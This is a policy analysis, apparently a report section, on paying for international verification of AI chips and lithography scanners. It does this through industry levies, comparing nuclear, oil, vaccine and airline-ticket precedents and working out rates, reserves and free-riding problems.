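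Because of the fixed charge, small sites pay more per chip. In the example, a lower-risk site with 1,000 chips pays $11 per chip, while one with 50,000 pays $1.20. The higher rate is useful because scattered chips cost more to inspect, and an operator that split 10,000 lower-risk chips among ten sites would pay $110,000 instead of $20,000. But a scheme that covered very small sites, such as a university with a few racks, would need a lower fixed charge for them.

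An agency cannot bill a site it has not found, and much of its early work would be searching for undeclared sites. If declared sites paid for the search, honest operators would bear the cost of looking for dishonest ones, and each fee increase would give small operators another reason not to declare their chips. The money for searching would have to come from states' dues, or from a charge on each chip when its maker sells it, before anyone can hide it.

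## Levies on an industry: what has been tried and proposed

A levy on a whole industry could pay for searches as well as inspections, because the amount due depends on what companies sell or produce, not on which sites inspectors visit. Governments never adopted the nearest proposal to a chip levy for verification, a charge on nuclear electricity to help fund the IAEA. But they have imposed levies on Iraqi oil exports to pay for weapons inspectors, on oil importers to compensate victims of tanker spills, on flu-vaccine makers to prepare for pandemics, and on airline passengers to buy medicines.

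### A charge on nuclear electricity

In 2011 Roger Howsley, director of the World Institute for Nuclear Security in Vienna, told Findlay that the IAEA's "business model" was unsustainable and that users should gradually start paying for its services. Findlay writes that a levy could be based on the nuclear electricity each country generates, its nuclear exports and imports (including uranium), or an index of the size and sophistication of its nuclear industry.

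John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, calculated what the first would raise at 0.015 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Reactors around the world generated about 2.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2014, so the charge would have brought in

2.4 trillion × $0.00015 = $360 million.

This is about twice the yardstick budget. A large reactor generating 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would owe $1.2 million. If its owner passed on the whole charge, a household using 4,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year would pay an extra 60 cents.

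In *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (2006), Thomas Shea, then an adviser at a US government laboratory, preferred a levy set as a percentage of a price. Every country would pay the same rate, and the income would rise with inflation without new negotiations, so the agency would avoid arguments over zero-growth budgets. He estimated that a 1% surcharge on nuclear generating costs would raise $700 million a year from the United States alone.

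That estimate looks too high. It implies generating costs of $70 billion, or about 9 cents for each of the roughly 790 billion kilowatt-hours that American reactors produced in 2006. That was about the retail price of electricity at the time, but running a reactor cost only a fraction of it. Shea's figure therefore fits a surcharge on retail prices better than one on generating costs. A treaty that set a percentage without specifying which price it applied to could leave a similar gap between expected and actual income.

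Shea pointed to an existing American charge of 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly seven times Carlson's rate, to fund the disposal of spent nuclear fuel. It brought in about $750 million a year and was easy to collect because few companies own reactors and every reactor has a meter. But the government abandoned its planned disposal site in Nevada. In 2013 a federal court ordered it to stop charging for disposal it had no plan to provide, and collection ended in 2014.

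Shea also wanted companies that export reactors to supply the inspectors' equipment and include the cost in the price. In a later version that Findlay describes, the IAEA would estimate the cost of applying safeguards to a new plant and ask the builder to add it to the buyer's bill. This charge would be easy to collect but would bring in money only when someone built a reactor.

The Commission of Eminent Persons, which reviewed the IAEA's future in 2008, suggested that states pay part of the "monetized value" of the risk that the agency's work removes, and that the agency consider user fees (IAEA, 2008). It did not recommend a levy on electricity, though it is sometimes grouped with proposals that do. The value of the removed risk would be very hard to estimate. If the agency's work lowered the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth €100 million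 a year, but if the reduction were 0.01 points, it would be worth €10 million. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk well enough to say which figure is right.

### Who would have paid, and who benefits

Findlay compared countries' dues with their use of nuclear power in two ways and got conflicting results. In 2014, Germany, Spain and the UK paid too little relative to the share of their own electricity that came from reactors, but too much relative to their share of the world's nuclear electricity. A charge per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity follows the second measure, so it would have raised the shares of dues paid by the United States, China, Canada, India, Russia and South Korea.

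Japan is the clearest case against charging for output. It shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so it would have paid nothing while they were idle. But inspectors still had to verify the fuel there, and Japan relied heavily on the agency's help after the accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 but still enriches uranium and makes nuclear fuel, both of which need inspection. A charge on each reactor's capacity, payable until inspectors no longer had to visit, would solve most of the problem.

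A levy on reactors would not reach countries that benefit from safeguards without having reactors. Australia exports uranium and gains from the assurance that its customers do not use it in weapons. Italy closed its own reactors but imports electricity from French ones. A second charge on uranium exports would cover Australia, which already charges its mines to track exported uranium. Taxing Italy's imports would be harder, because electricity from different power stations mixes in the grid.

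Another objection concerns the recognised nuclear-weapon states. American reactors generated about a third of the world's nuclear electricity in 2014, so their owners would have owed about $120 million, although the IAEA inspects very little in the United States. If countries instead paid for their own inspections, China would pay little despite having the fastest-growing reactor fleet, while South Korea and Japan would pay a lot. Findlay suggests a formula based on the number and size of nuclear plants, whatever the country's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That seems right if the levy, like dues, pays for assurance about everyone's nuclear material.

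Resistance from payers was probably the bigger obstacle. Most governments already thought they paid too much. Findlay expected developing countries to see even a charge limited to safeguards as a tax on modern technology, and supporters of nuclear power could question an extra charge on a low-carbon energy source. A few large losers would have had good reason to oppose the change, and the winners would have gained too little to fight for it.

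Income from the levy could also have fallen just when the agency needed it. World nuclear output dropped by about a tenth between 2010 and 2012, mainly because of the shutdowns in Japan. At Carlson's rate, that would have cost the IAEA around $40 million a year. According to *Alternate Funding Sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Toomey, Wyse and colleagues, 2012), about 200 IAEA staff kept its emergency centre running around the clock for 54 days after the accident, and the response used up all the uncommitted money in the agency's safety and security programme.

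### Why the nuclear levy went nowhere

Toomey and colleagues wrote their study for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which wanted new sources of money for the IAEA. They rejected a tax on nuclear facilities because states would fight over how to calculate it and the IAEA had no legal power to tax anyone. Members could amend the IAEA's statute, but even small amendments take many years. In 2016 Findlay was still urging states to ratify an amendment, approved in 1999, that would let the IAEA budget for two years at a time.

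The study recommended an endowment of about €2 billion from philanthropists and companies. The researchers assumed that demands on the agency would grow by 5% a year and its budget by 1%, and calculated that the returns could fill the gap until 2030. They did not assess whether anyone would give that much. They also supported one part of the levy idea, basing each state's safeguards dues on the size of its nuclear industry or the amount of inspection it needs. Governments would still pay, so the IAEA would not need the power to tax companies.

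Interest in a levy seems to have faded since then. To help the IAEA cope with many more reactors, Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, proposed a contingency fund for crises and a voluntary fund for countries building their first nuclear plants, which reactor builders and operators could also support. He told Mintz in an interview that Russia and China should contribute more because they are building so many reactors. Neither the study nor the interview proposes a compulsory levy, and nor does the column that Carlson co-wrote for The Korea Times in September 2026.

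### Iraqi oil and the weapons inspectors

The UN has funded inspectors from an industry's sales once, in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the cost of finding and destroying its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Oil exports under the oil-for-food programme began in December 1996, and buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. The inspectors received 0.8% of this money, according to both the UN Office of the Iraq Programme and the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war. Most of the rest paid for food, medicine and other civilian supplies, and for war reparations.

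Iraq exported about $65 billion of oil under the programme before the invasion of March 2003. If the inspectors' share was 0.8% throughout, it came to about $520 million, or about $7 million a month.

The first inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), relied largely on experts whom governments lent and paid. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which badly damaged the commission's reputation for independence. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) explains that its staff were UN employees and that its money came from the oil programme.

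The oil money made that change affordable but did not cause it. Governments could still recommend candidates, but they no longer paid the inspectors' salaries. The Council could have hired UN employees using dues instead, so the case is good evidence that a levy can support an independent staff, but it does not show that independence requires a levy.

The income also continued when inspections stopped. Iraq kept UNSCOM's and then UNMOVIC's inspectors out from December 1998 to November 2002, and a fee per visit would have raised nothing in that time. The oil money let UNMOVIC hire and train people who were ready to start when Iraq admitted them.

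The inspectors' income depended on Iraq's oil exports and had little to do with what the inspectors needed. Exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to less than 1 million, according to UN News' *UN’s humanitarian effort in Iraq suffers severe budget gap*, and the lost sales came to $3.2 billion. The inspectors' share of that would have been about $26 million. Iraq could lower their income by exporting less, and the oil it smuggled to its neighbours outside the programme contributed nothing.

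Despite these losses, the account had more money than the inspectors could spend. The oil-for-food programme closed in November 2003, but UNMOVIC kept working from its balance. The Washington Times (2005) reported that this cost $1 million a month and that Iraq's new government was losing patience with the expense, since nobody had found any banned weapons. Iraq's UN ambassador called UNMOVIC and the IAEA's inspectors "irrelevant", according to RFE/RL, and asked the UN to hand over some $400 million of oil money that it still held. The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007. The UN's *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2008) records that $65 million moved from the inspection account to Iraq's development fund in 2006 and 2007.

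A chip agreement could collect money the way the UN did from Iraq's oil sales, by taking the inspectors' share out of each sale before the seller received the rest. Iraq put up with this because it had lost a war and could not legally sell its oil any other way, and no agreement could impose those terms on the United States or China. A levy that outlasts its purpose would also cause resentment in any country, so the charge should end on a set date unless members renew it.

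### Oil importers and tanker spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are an example of a levy system that states join voluntarily. These intergovernmental bodies in London compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers when the shipowner's insurance does not cover all the damage. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has about 120 member states and can bring total compensation for one spill to roughly $280 million.

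Companies, rather than governments, pay for the fund. Under its founding treaty, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute. The member states decide how much money the fund needs, and its staff divide that by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne and bill each company directly. For example, if the fund needs £15 million and companies received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate is one penny per tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes owes £100,000.

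The threshold leaves out small importers, so the fund bills only a few hundred companies. Each government must make sure that companies on its territory pay, using penalties under its own law if necessary, and the fund can sue companies that don't. Companies usually pay, so collecting payment is not the fund's main difficulty.

Its main difficulty is finding out whom to bill. Governments must report each year which companies received oil and how much, and for years a sizeable minority have reported late or not at all. In the example above, if a country whose companies received 50 million tonnes sent no report, the other companies would have to pay about 3.4% more for the fund to raise the same amount. The treaty makes a government that fails to report liable for the loss, but the loss is hard to prove without the missing report.

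In 2008 member states decided that if a country was two or more years behind with its reports, the fund would hold back compensation owed to its public authorities until it caught up. Fishermen and hotel owners in that country could still collect. A newer Supplementary Fund, which covers larger spills, pays nothing for a spill in a country with missing reports until the country sends them, and the refusal becomes permanent if they don't arrive within a year of a formal warning. It also treats every member as having received at least a million tonnes of oil, so that every member contributes.

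These penalties work best on countries that expect a spill. A country with little tanker traffic loses almost nothing by failing to report, and a chip agreement would have the same problem with a country that did not care whether others were inspected. The agreement would need a penalty that mattered to every country with chips, such as a ban on new chip imports until the reports arrived.

The fund's other weakness is that countries can stay out of it. The United States never joined and runs its own spill fund, and China takes part only for Hong Kong. Both could do this because tankers can deliver to a country just as easily whether or not it belongs. They would find a chip levy harder to ignore if the countries that make chips and scanners charged it on every sale.

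### Flu vaccines and virus samples

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies that make flu vaccines, drugs and tests using WHO's laboratory network pay an annual contribution.

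WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework sets a total contribution and then divides it among companies. Member states fixed the total at half the cost of running the laboratory network, which was about $56 million in 2010, so companies together owe $28 million a year. Companies fall into bands according to their average sales of flu products, and those in higher bands pay more. This gives WHO a predictable sum even in years when vaccine sales are poor, but the total stayed at $28 million for more than a decade, so inflation reduced its value.

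WHO has collected most of the money, although some companies have paid late or disputed what they owed. The framework is a resolution, not a treaty, and WHO has no power to fine companies. It relies on their wish to keep good relations with the network that tells them each season which viruses to target. There are also few enough companies that WHO can deal with each individually.

WHO relies on the companies' own sales figures because it has no independent record. A company that underreported its sales could drop into a lower band, and the others would cover the difference. This matters less for $28 million than it would for a larger levy, where an audit would be worth the cost.

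### Airline tickets

Findlay argued that the nuclear levy would meet the same resistance as French President Jacques Chirac's proposed tax on airline tickets to fund development goals. He wrote that Chirac's proposal "sank without a trace", despite the support of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan.

France began charging a tax on air tickets in July 2006, at rates from €1 for a short economy flight to €40 for a long one in business class. That September, France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and the UK launched Unitaid, an agency hosted by WHO that helps poorer countries get medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The French tax raised more than €150 million a year and became Unitaid's largest source of income.

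Findlay is right that the tax never became global. Only a few other countries adopted it, including Chile, South Korea, Cameroon and Mali, and several of Unitaid's founders chose to contribute in other ways. But it raised large sums, and although airlines disliked it, they had to collect it because French tax law required it. It is therefore poor evidence that industry resistance would have stopped a nuclear levy.

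France also capped the amount of the tax that went to development aid and kept the excess. In March 2025 it raised the lowest rate from €2.63 to €7.40 to help reduce its budget deficit, not to buy more medicines. Governments that collected a chip levy could do the same unless the agreement required them to pass on a fixed share of the proceeds.

### What made the levies collectable

| | Who hands over the money | Measure | Pressure to pay |
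|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi oil share | Oil buyers, through a UN account | Value of sales | No other legal way to buy the oil |
| Oil pollution funds | A few hundred importers | Tonnes received by sea | National penalties and lawsuits |
| Flu contribution | Makers of flu products | Sales, in bands | Relations with WHO's laboratories |
| French ticket tax | Airlines | Passengers | French tax law |
| Nuclear electricity (never adopted) | Reactor operators | Kilowatt-hours | None without new laws |

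The number of companies that pay a levy matters more than the number of people who ultimately bear its cost. Millions of passengers paid the French tax, but only the airlines had to file returns. The oil funds also keep the number of payers small through their 150,000-tonne threshold, but this exempts small importers.

Levies are easier to collect on goods that someone already counts. Ports record tonnes of oil and airlines know how many passengers they carry, so a tax collector can check a return against records kept for other reasons. But an international body can't use those records if the governments that hold them don't send them. The oil funds would lose less money if they could get figures from oil shippers as well as from the governments of receiving countries.

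National governments are also much better at enforcing payment than international bodies are. The flu contribution is a partial exception, but it is small and its payers want something from WHO in return. The oil funds and the French tax raise larger sums, and both rely on national law.

A levy on nuclear power would have been easy to collect, since there are few operators and every reactor's output is metered, but nobody with the power to impose it wanted to. In return for their levies, oil importers got a fund that pays for spills, and vaccine makers got access to virus samples. Reactor operators would have got nothing new, because states' dues already paid for nuclear inspections. Chip companies might accept a levy more readily if it brought them something new, such as faster export approval.

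## A levy on sales of AI chips or lithography scanners

No government or researcher seems to have published a plan to pay for compute verification with a levy on chips or scanners. Both draft treaties rely on states' dues. In the nearest proposal, Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay for independent checks on their models without choosing the checker. Larger companies would pay more, on a sliding scale like that of the International Accord, under which clothing brands fund safety inspections at their suppliers' factories. The money would pay for evaluating AI models, not counting chips.

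Most proposals to tax AI have purposes other than paying for verification. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund, and a plan from Senator Mark Kelly for technology firms to help pay for workers and infrastructure. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes spending money from tax penalties on public safety work. The US government already takes a share of some AI chip sales to China, which is in effect an export tax according to the Tax Policy Center, but none of that money goes to international inspectors.

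Faivre and Cen make the closest argument to a case for a verification levy: that a tax on the AI industry would give regulators a steadier income than annual budgets do. Congress gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for 2026. A levy of 0.01% on the data-centre sales of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, would raise nearly twice that. But their argument is about national regulators, and an international agency would also have to decide which country collects the money.

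### What to charge and where to collect

A levy could apply at any of four points between the scanner factory and the data centre.

| Levy on | Who hands over the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New scanners | ASML for EUV; ASML, Nikon, Canon and China's SMEE for DUV | Makers of phone and car chips pay too |
| Processed wafers | Chip factories such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | Most wafers have nothing to do with AI |
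| Finished AI chips | Designers such as Nvidia and AMD, or the plants that package their chips | Some companies design chips for themselves and never sell them |
| Computing capacity | Chip designers or data-centre operators | Faster chips pay more but cost no more to inspect |

A levy would be easiest to collect on scanners, because ASML sells only a few hundred new ones a year and needs a government licence to export the most advanced. The levy would also fall on companies that make phone and car chips, but inspectors would have to check their scanners anyway, because a scanner that prints phone chips one year can print AI chips the next.

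Wafers are a worse choice because TSMC makes AI chips and smartphone chips with some of the same processes. The finished chips are much easier to tell apart. According to the notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, current AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

A charge on sales of finished chips would miss many of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Faivre and Cen find the same weakness in a tax on rented computing power, which companies could avoid by building their own data centres. They propose taxing internal use as well, with a fixed charge per unit because internal use has no sale price. For chips, the best place to apply such a charge is the packaging plant, which joins the processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging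 method that frontier AI chips use, and that no alternative matches its scale. TSMC could bill the company that ordered the chips, whether or not it planned to sell them.

Customs offices would be more useful for checking that the maker had already paid the levy than for collecting it from importers. Chips that stay in the country where they are made never pass through customs, and many others cross borders inside servers, so officials would have to work out how many chips each server holds.

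A charge on computing capacity could be based on each chip's rated speed, which designers publish. Charging for actual use would be much harder because someone would have to measure it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's software can access them.

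The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, describes Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between taxing the stock of AI hardware and taxing the flow of computing it does. For verification, taxing the stock works better. An idle chip still needs inspection because its owner could switch it on, but a tax on use would raise no money from it. A levy on nuclear electricity would have had the same problem with reactors left idle after Fukushima.

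### A fixed charge or a percentage

A levy set as a percentage of the sale price brings in more as prices rise, which is why Shea preferred one for nuclear power. But the seller controls that price. Nvidia sells chips in racks together with networking equipment and software, and it could reduce the levy by assigning more of the bill to software. A Chinese chip designer and a state-owned data centre could agree on almost any price.

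A fixed charge per chip or scanner requires only a count, which the agency would already have from its register of serial numbers. Members could raise the charge each year with inflation. The charge would also help make the register more complete, because a company that wanted proof of payment would have to declare the chip. A company could avoid the charge by hiding the chip, but saving $30 or $40 is a weak reason to risk losing access to new chips.

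A fixed charge seems better for both chips and scanners, though a percentage is still convenient for comparing how heavy a levy would be.

### The rate

The rate is the annual budget divided by annual taxed sales. To raise the yardstick budget of €172.4 million, a levy on €100 billion of sales would need a rate of

€172.4 million ÷ €100 billion = 0.17%,

and a levy on €10 billion would need 1.7%.

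In its accounts, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026, of which $193.7 billion came from data centres. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025 at the midpoint, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. This implies 2025 sales of about €32.7 billion. The table counts a dollar as a euro, as the IAEA does.

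| Taxed sales | Billions | Rate for the yardstick budget |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2025 | 32.7 | 0.53% |
| ASML, 2026 forecast | 44.5 | 0.39% |
| Nvidia, all sales, year to January 2026 | 215.9 | 0.080% |
| Nvidia, data centres only, same year | 193.7 | 0.089% |
| Nvidia, data centres, latest quarter times four | 430.4 | 0.040% |

At 0.089%, the levy on a $31,000 chip would be about $28. Paying the whole yardstick budget would take 0.14% of Nvidia's profit for the year. A levy on only ASML's new scanners would need a higher rate than the table shows, because ASML's sales also include servicing and upgrades for machines it has already delivered. If new machines made up three-quarters of its 2025 sales, the rate on them would be 0.70%.

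If compute verification cost ten times the yardstick budget, a levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales alone could cover it at a rate of only 0.89%. A levy on ASML's 2025 sales would have to be 5.3%, which is large enough for its customers to notice.

### Yearly sales and a growing stock

Inspectors would have to check every scanner in use, but a levy on sales brings in money only when someone buys a new one. Whether the income covers the work depends on how long scanners last. Suppose that N machines are in use, each one lasts L years and costs c a year to inspect, and a new one sells for p. If the number of machines is steady, owners replace N/L of them each year, so a levy at rate r raises r × p × N/L. Inspections cost c × N. Setting the two equal gives

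r = cL/p.

No agency inspects scanners yet, so the inspection figures here are illustrative. If inspecting one machine costs €50,000 a year and the machine lasts 20 years, the total is €1 million. That is 0.5% of the price of a €200 million machine, roughly what an EUV scanner costs, but 5% of the price of a €20 million DUV scanner.

A levy set at the same percentage of every scanner's price would make buyers of expensive machines pay part of the cost of inspecting cheap ones. If ASML sold four €20 million machines for every €200 million one, and each machine needed €1 million of inspections, the rate would have to be about 1.8%. The buyer of the expensive machine would pay about €3.6 million, and each of the others less than €360,000. A fixed charge of €1 million per machine avoids this, although it weighs more heavily on chipmakers that use older technology.

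Growing sales keep the levy rate low, but only while the growth lasts. If sales had grown by 10% a year for 20 years, the number of machines in use would be 9.4 times the latest year's sales, instead of 20 times with constant sales, and the rate for a €200 million machine would be 0.23%. If growth stopped, the rate would have to more than double over the next two decades, with no change in the inspections. If sales then fell by half, the rate would have to rise to about 1%, because most of the old machines would still be running.

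An agency founded now would start in a period of fast growth. ASML plans to increase its capacity for its main EUV scanners and its most advanced DUV scanners by about 30% each in 2027, and 金融界 reports that some customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. Members could easily set a low rate in those years and then resist raising it, as governments resist raising the IAEA's budget.

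The mismatch is smaller for chips because they last only a few years. Each frontier AI chip's share of the yardstick budget is about $8.50 a year, so inspecting one for five years costs about $43, or 0.14% of the price of a $31,000 chip. Grunewald's estimate of about $3 a year, including repeat inspections, would lower the rate to 0.05%. If chip sales collapsed, most of the old chips would leave service within five years, so inspection costs would fall too.

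A levy would also charge owners nothing for equipment they already have. In the first year, buyers of new machines would pay to inspect every older one as well. For example, a company buying its first ten scanners would help pay to inspect the hundred that a competitor already owned. States' dues or a yearly fee on older machines could fund those inspections until the owners scrapped the machines.

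### Paying for future inspections at the time of sale

The agency could instead collect the whole cost of a machine's future inspections when the manufacturer sells it, and invest the money. Each year's inspection would then come out of the fund. At 3% interest, paying for €50,000 of inspections at the end of each year for 20 years requires

€50,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 = about €744,000.

The levy is about €740,000, which is 0.37% of the price of a €200 million machine and 3.7% of the price of a €20 million one. It is less than the €1 million of inspections it pays for because the fund earns interest.

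| Time since the sale | Money left for that machine |
|---|---|
| At the sale | €744,000 |
| 1 year | €716,000 |
| 10 years | €427,000 |
| 20 years | €0 |

The agency could then keep inspecting the machine even if sales stopped. The rate would not have to change when growth slowed, because each buyer would pay only for the machine it bought. The fund would also make the agency harder to pressure, as an endowment would.

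The charge for a chip with a five-year life and inspection costs of $8.50 a year would be about $39. That is only $4 less than the cost without interest, so paying in advance matters far less for chips than for scanners.

The fund could still run short if its 3% return is not measured after inflation, or if machines run for more than 20 years. If inspection costs rose by 2% a year and the fund earned only 3% before inflation, each machine would need about €904,000 instead of €744,000. If the fund did earn 3% after inflation but a machine ran for 30 years, that machine would need about €980,000. The agreement could cover the extra years by charging the owner €50,000 a year from the twenty-first year.

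A large fund would also tempt finance ministers to borrow from it or to argue that new buyers should pay less. If manufacturers sold 300 machines a year, the fund would grow to about €2.6 billion after 20 years, when inspections would cost €300 million a year. The treaty would need to ban such loans and discounts, and to have the money managed by a board that the largest payers did not control.

The fund could also make disposal easier to track. If an owner proved that it had destroyed a machine early, the agency could refund the money remaining for that machine. The owner of a ten-year-old scanner could then receive up to €427,000 by reporting its destruction. This would help because inspectors have to look for any scanner that disappears from the records.

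### Two companies and their customers

ASML would pay all of a levy on EUV scanners, an extreme version of the IAEA's dependence on the United States, which owes 25% of the agency's dues. A levy on Nvidia's chips would be almost as concentrated. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that two direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year.

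Relying on a single company carries limited risk because the company cannot legally pay late. Its government is a bigger risk. If the Dutch tax office collected the levy, the Netherlands could stop all of the agency's income, and a larger ally might press it to do so. Buyers could avoid this by paying the agency directly before ASML shipped a scanner, with proof of payment as a condition of the export licence. The money would then come from chipmakers in several countries, and the Netherlands would only have to check receipts.

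Combining the two levies would also help. If half of the yardstick budget came from scanners and half from chips, the rates on 2025 sales would be about 0.26% for ASML and 0.04% for Nvidia's data-centre business. A dispute with either company or its government would then threaten only half of the income.

Companies that pay a levy might still try to influence inspections. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought 56% of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in its latest quarter. They also run many of the sites that inspectors would visit. A levy would give them less influence than a fee for each visit, because they would owe it whether or not they passed inspection. They would be more likely to lobby for a lower rate, and members could limit this by fixing the calculation in the treaty.

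### An agency that earns more when sales rise

If the levy were a fixed percentage of sales, the agency would gain from every extra chip sold. A rate of 0.132% on all of Nvidia's sales for the year to January 2025 would have raised the yardstick budget. The same rate would have raised $285 million a year later, and would raise about $612 million a year at the pace of the latest quarter, when Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion.

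Some extra income from higher sales would be justified, because more chips mean more inspections. But the agency's staff would have a financial interest in the industry's growth, which some agreements might aim to stop. The treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring production proves impossible. An ordinary levy would then bring in nothing, while inspectors would still have millions of existing chips to monitor. A director who thought such a ban was necessary would have to recommend ending the agency's own income from the levy.

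Members can keep the agency's staff from gaining from higher sales by setting the budget before they set the charge, as the oil pollution funds do. Any surplus would then reduce the next year's charge or go into the reserve. Payment in advance also removes much of the conflict of interest, because the agency would already hold the money to inspect chips sold since the levy began.

### Swings in the chip market

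Chip sales can fall sharply, as they did in 2001, when worldwide semiconductor sales dropped by about a third. A similar drop would cut the income from a levy that raised €172.4 million to about €115 million, leaving a gap of €57 million. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover three such years, and the agency could build it up during a boom without raising the rate much. Collecting a full year's reserve from Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2026 would have added 0.089% to the levy rate.

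Government decisions can also suddenly remove part of the levy's base. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government required a licence for sales of its H20 chip to China. A country that wanted to cut the agency's income could tighten its export rules and cite national security.

Scanner sales are easier to predict, at least for now. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that ASML's planned production will fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. An agency with a levy on scanners could estimate its income from ASML's order book. But customers can postpone orders in a slump, so the agency would still need a reserve.

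### Who bears the cost

The company that pays the levy may pass the cost on to its customers. If ASML added the levy to its prices, the cost would pass to chipmakers, then to Nvidia and its rivals, then to cloud companies, and finally to people who use AI. A manufacturer that cannot meet demand can usually raise its prices without losing sales, so ASML's customers would probably bear most of the cost for the next few years.

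The amount per chip would be tiny. If a scanner exposes a million wafers a year and its inspections cost €50,000 a year, they add 5 cents to each exposure. A wafer that passes through EUV scanners 20 times and DUV scanners 60 times would then cost €4 more, or about 7 cents for each of the 60 large AI chips made from it. These numbers are illustrative too, but even a total ten times higher would be less than €1 per chip.

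Critics of AI taxes have much larger charges in mind. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on AI would raise prices, discourage small firms from adopting AI and slow productivity growth. Albrecht likewise advises anyone who cares about output to avoid a compute tax. These are strong arguments against a tax big enough to replace lost income tax or slow AI development, but a levy of less than 0.1% on chips would do little of either. The objections would apply fully if members later used the levy to restrain AI or to fund other things.

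A small levy on revenue can hurt companies with thin profit margins. In August 2026 the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed a tax on data centres, which Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, describes as a low single-digit percentage of their gross revenue. He warns that it could push their tax rates above 100%. A 3% tax on revenue, for example, would take the entire profit of a company that earns 3 cents on each dollar. A verification levy should therefore come from companies such as Nvidia, which kept 71% of its revenue after production costs in its 2026 financial year, rather than from the distributors that resell its chips.

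The Senate proposal would also exempt small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not serve the largest cloud companies. That is sensible for a tax meant to raise money from big firms, but an inspectorate can't ignore small sites. A levy on chips would cover the equipment at sites of every size without anyone having to define a data centre.

### Resale

Chipmakers sell old scanners to each other, and distributors pass chips along chains of resellers. A levy on every sale would tax the same chip or scanner several times and give sellers a reason to hide transfers that inspectors want to know about. A levy on only the first sale would avoid both problems, but the agency would still have to inspect the equipment after it was resold.

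The simplest rule is to charge the levy once per serial number and keep the payment assigned to that machine when it is resold. If a chipmaker in South Korea sold a ten-year-old scanner to one in Malaysia, the €427,000 left in the fund would pay for inspections there. The buyer would have to register the transfer before the agency accepted the machine as paid for. If a used scanner predated the levy, its next registered owner could pay for its remaining years. At €50,000 a year for ten years, that would also be €427,000.

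Registration would not stop smuggling, because smugglers would not register their chips. But the levy would add at most a minor motive to smuggle, since companies that smuggle chips are usually trying to avoid export controls or a limit on how many they can own.

### Countries that make their own chips and scanners

Free-riding is the hardest problem, and China is the main case. In its forecast for the current quarter, Nvidia assumes that it will sell no data-centre processors there, so a levy on Nvidia would collect nothing from Chinese buyers. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC can make them, and SMEE makes DUV scanners. If China did not collect the levy, all three would avoid it on domestic sales, and their market share would probably grow as Beijing replaced foreign suppliers.

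The levy itself would add little to that trend for chips, since a $39 charge on a $31,000 chip would not persuade anyone to switch to Huawei. But a €744,000 charge would add 3.7% to the price of a €20 million older DUV scanner. If Japan stayed outside the agreement as well, Nikon and Canon would gain the same advantage over ASML. The agreement should therefore include every country that makes scanners before it charges for DUV machines, or else use dues to pay for inspecting them.

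The larger loss is in China's share of the cost, which would be €33.2 million in dues on the yardstick budget. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to China, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the levy fell on countries in the same proportion, China would pay about €9.6 million, even if Beijing collected it honestly from Chinese companies. The United States would also lose by the change. It would owe €43.1 million in dues, whereas cloud companies, most of them American, would pay about €96 million if they bore 56% of the levy, their share of Nvidia's latest data-centre sales.

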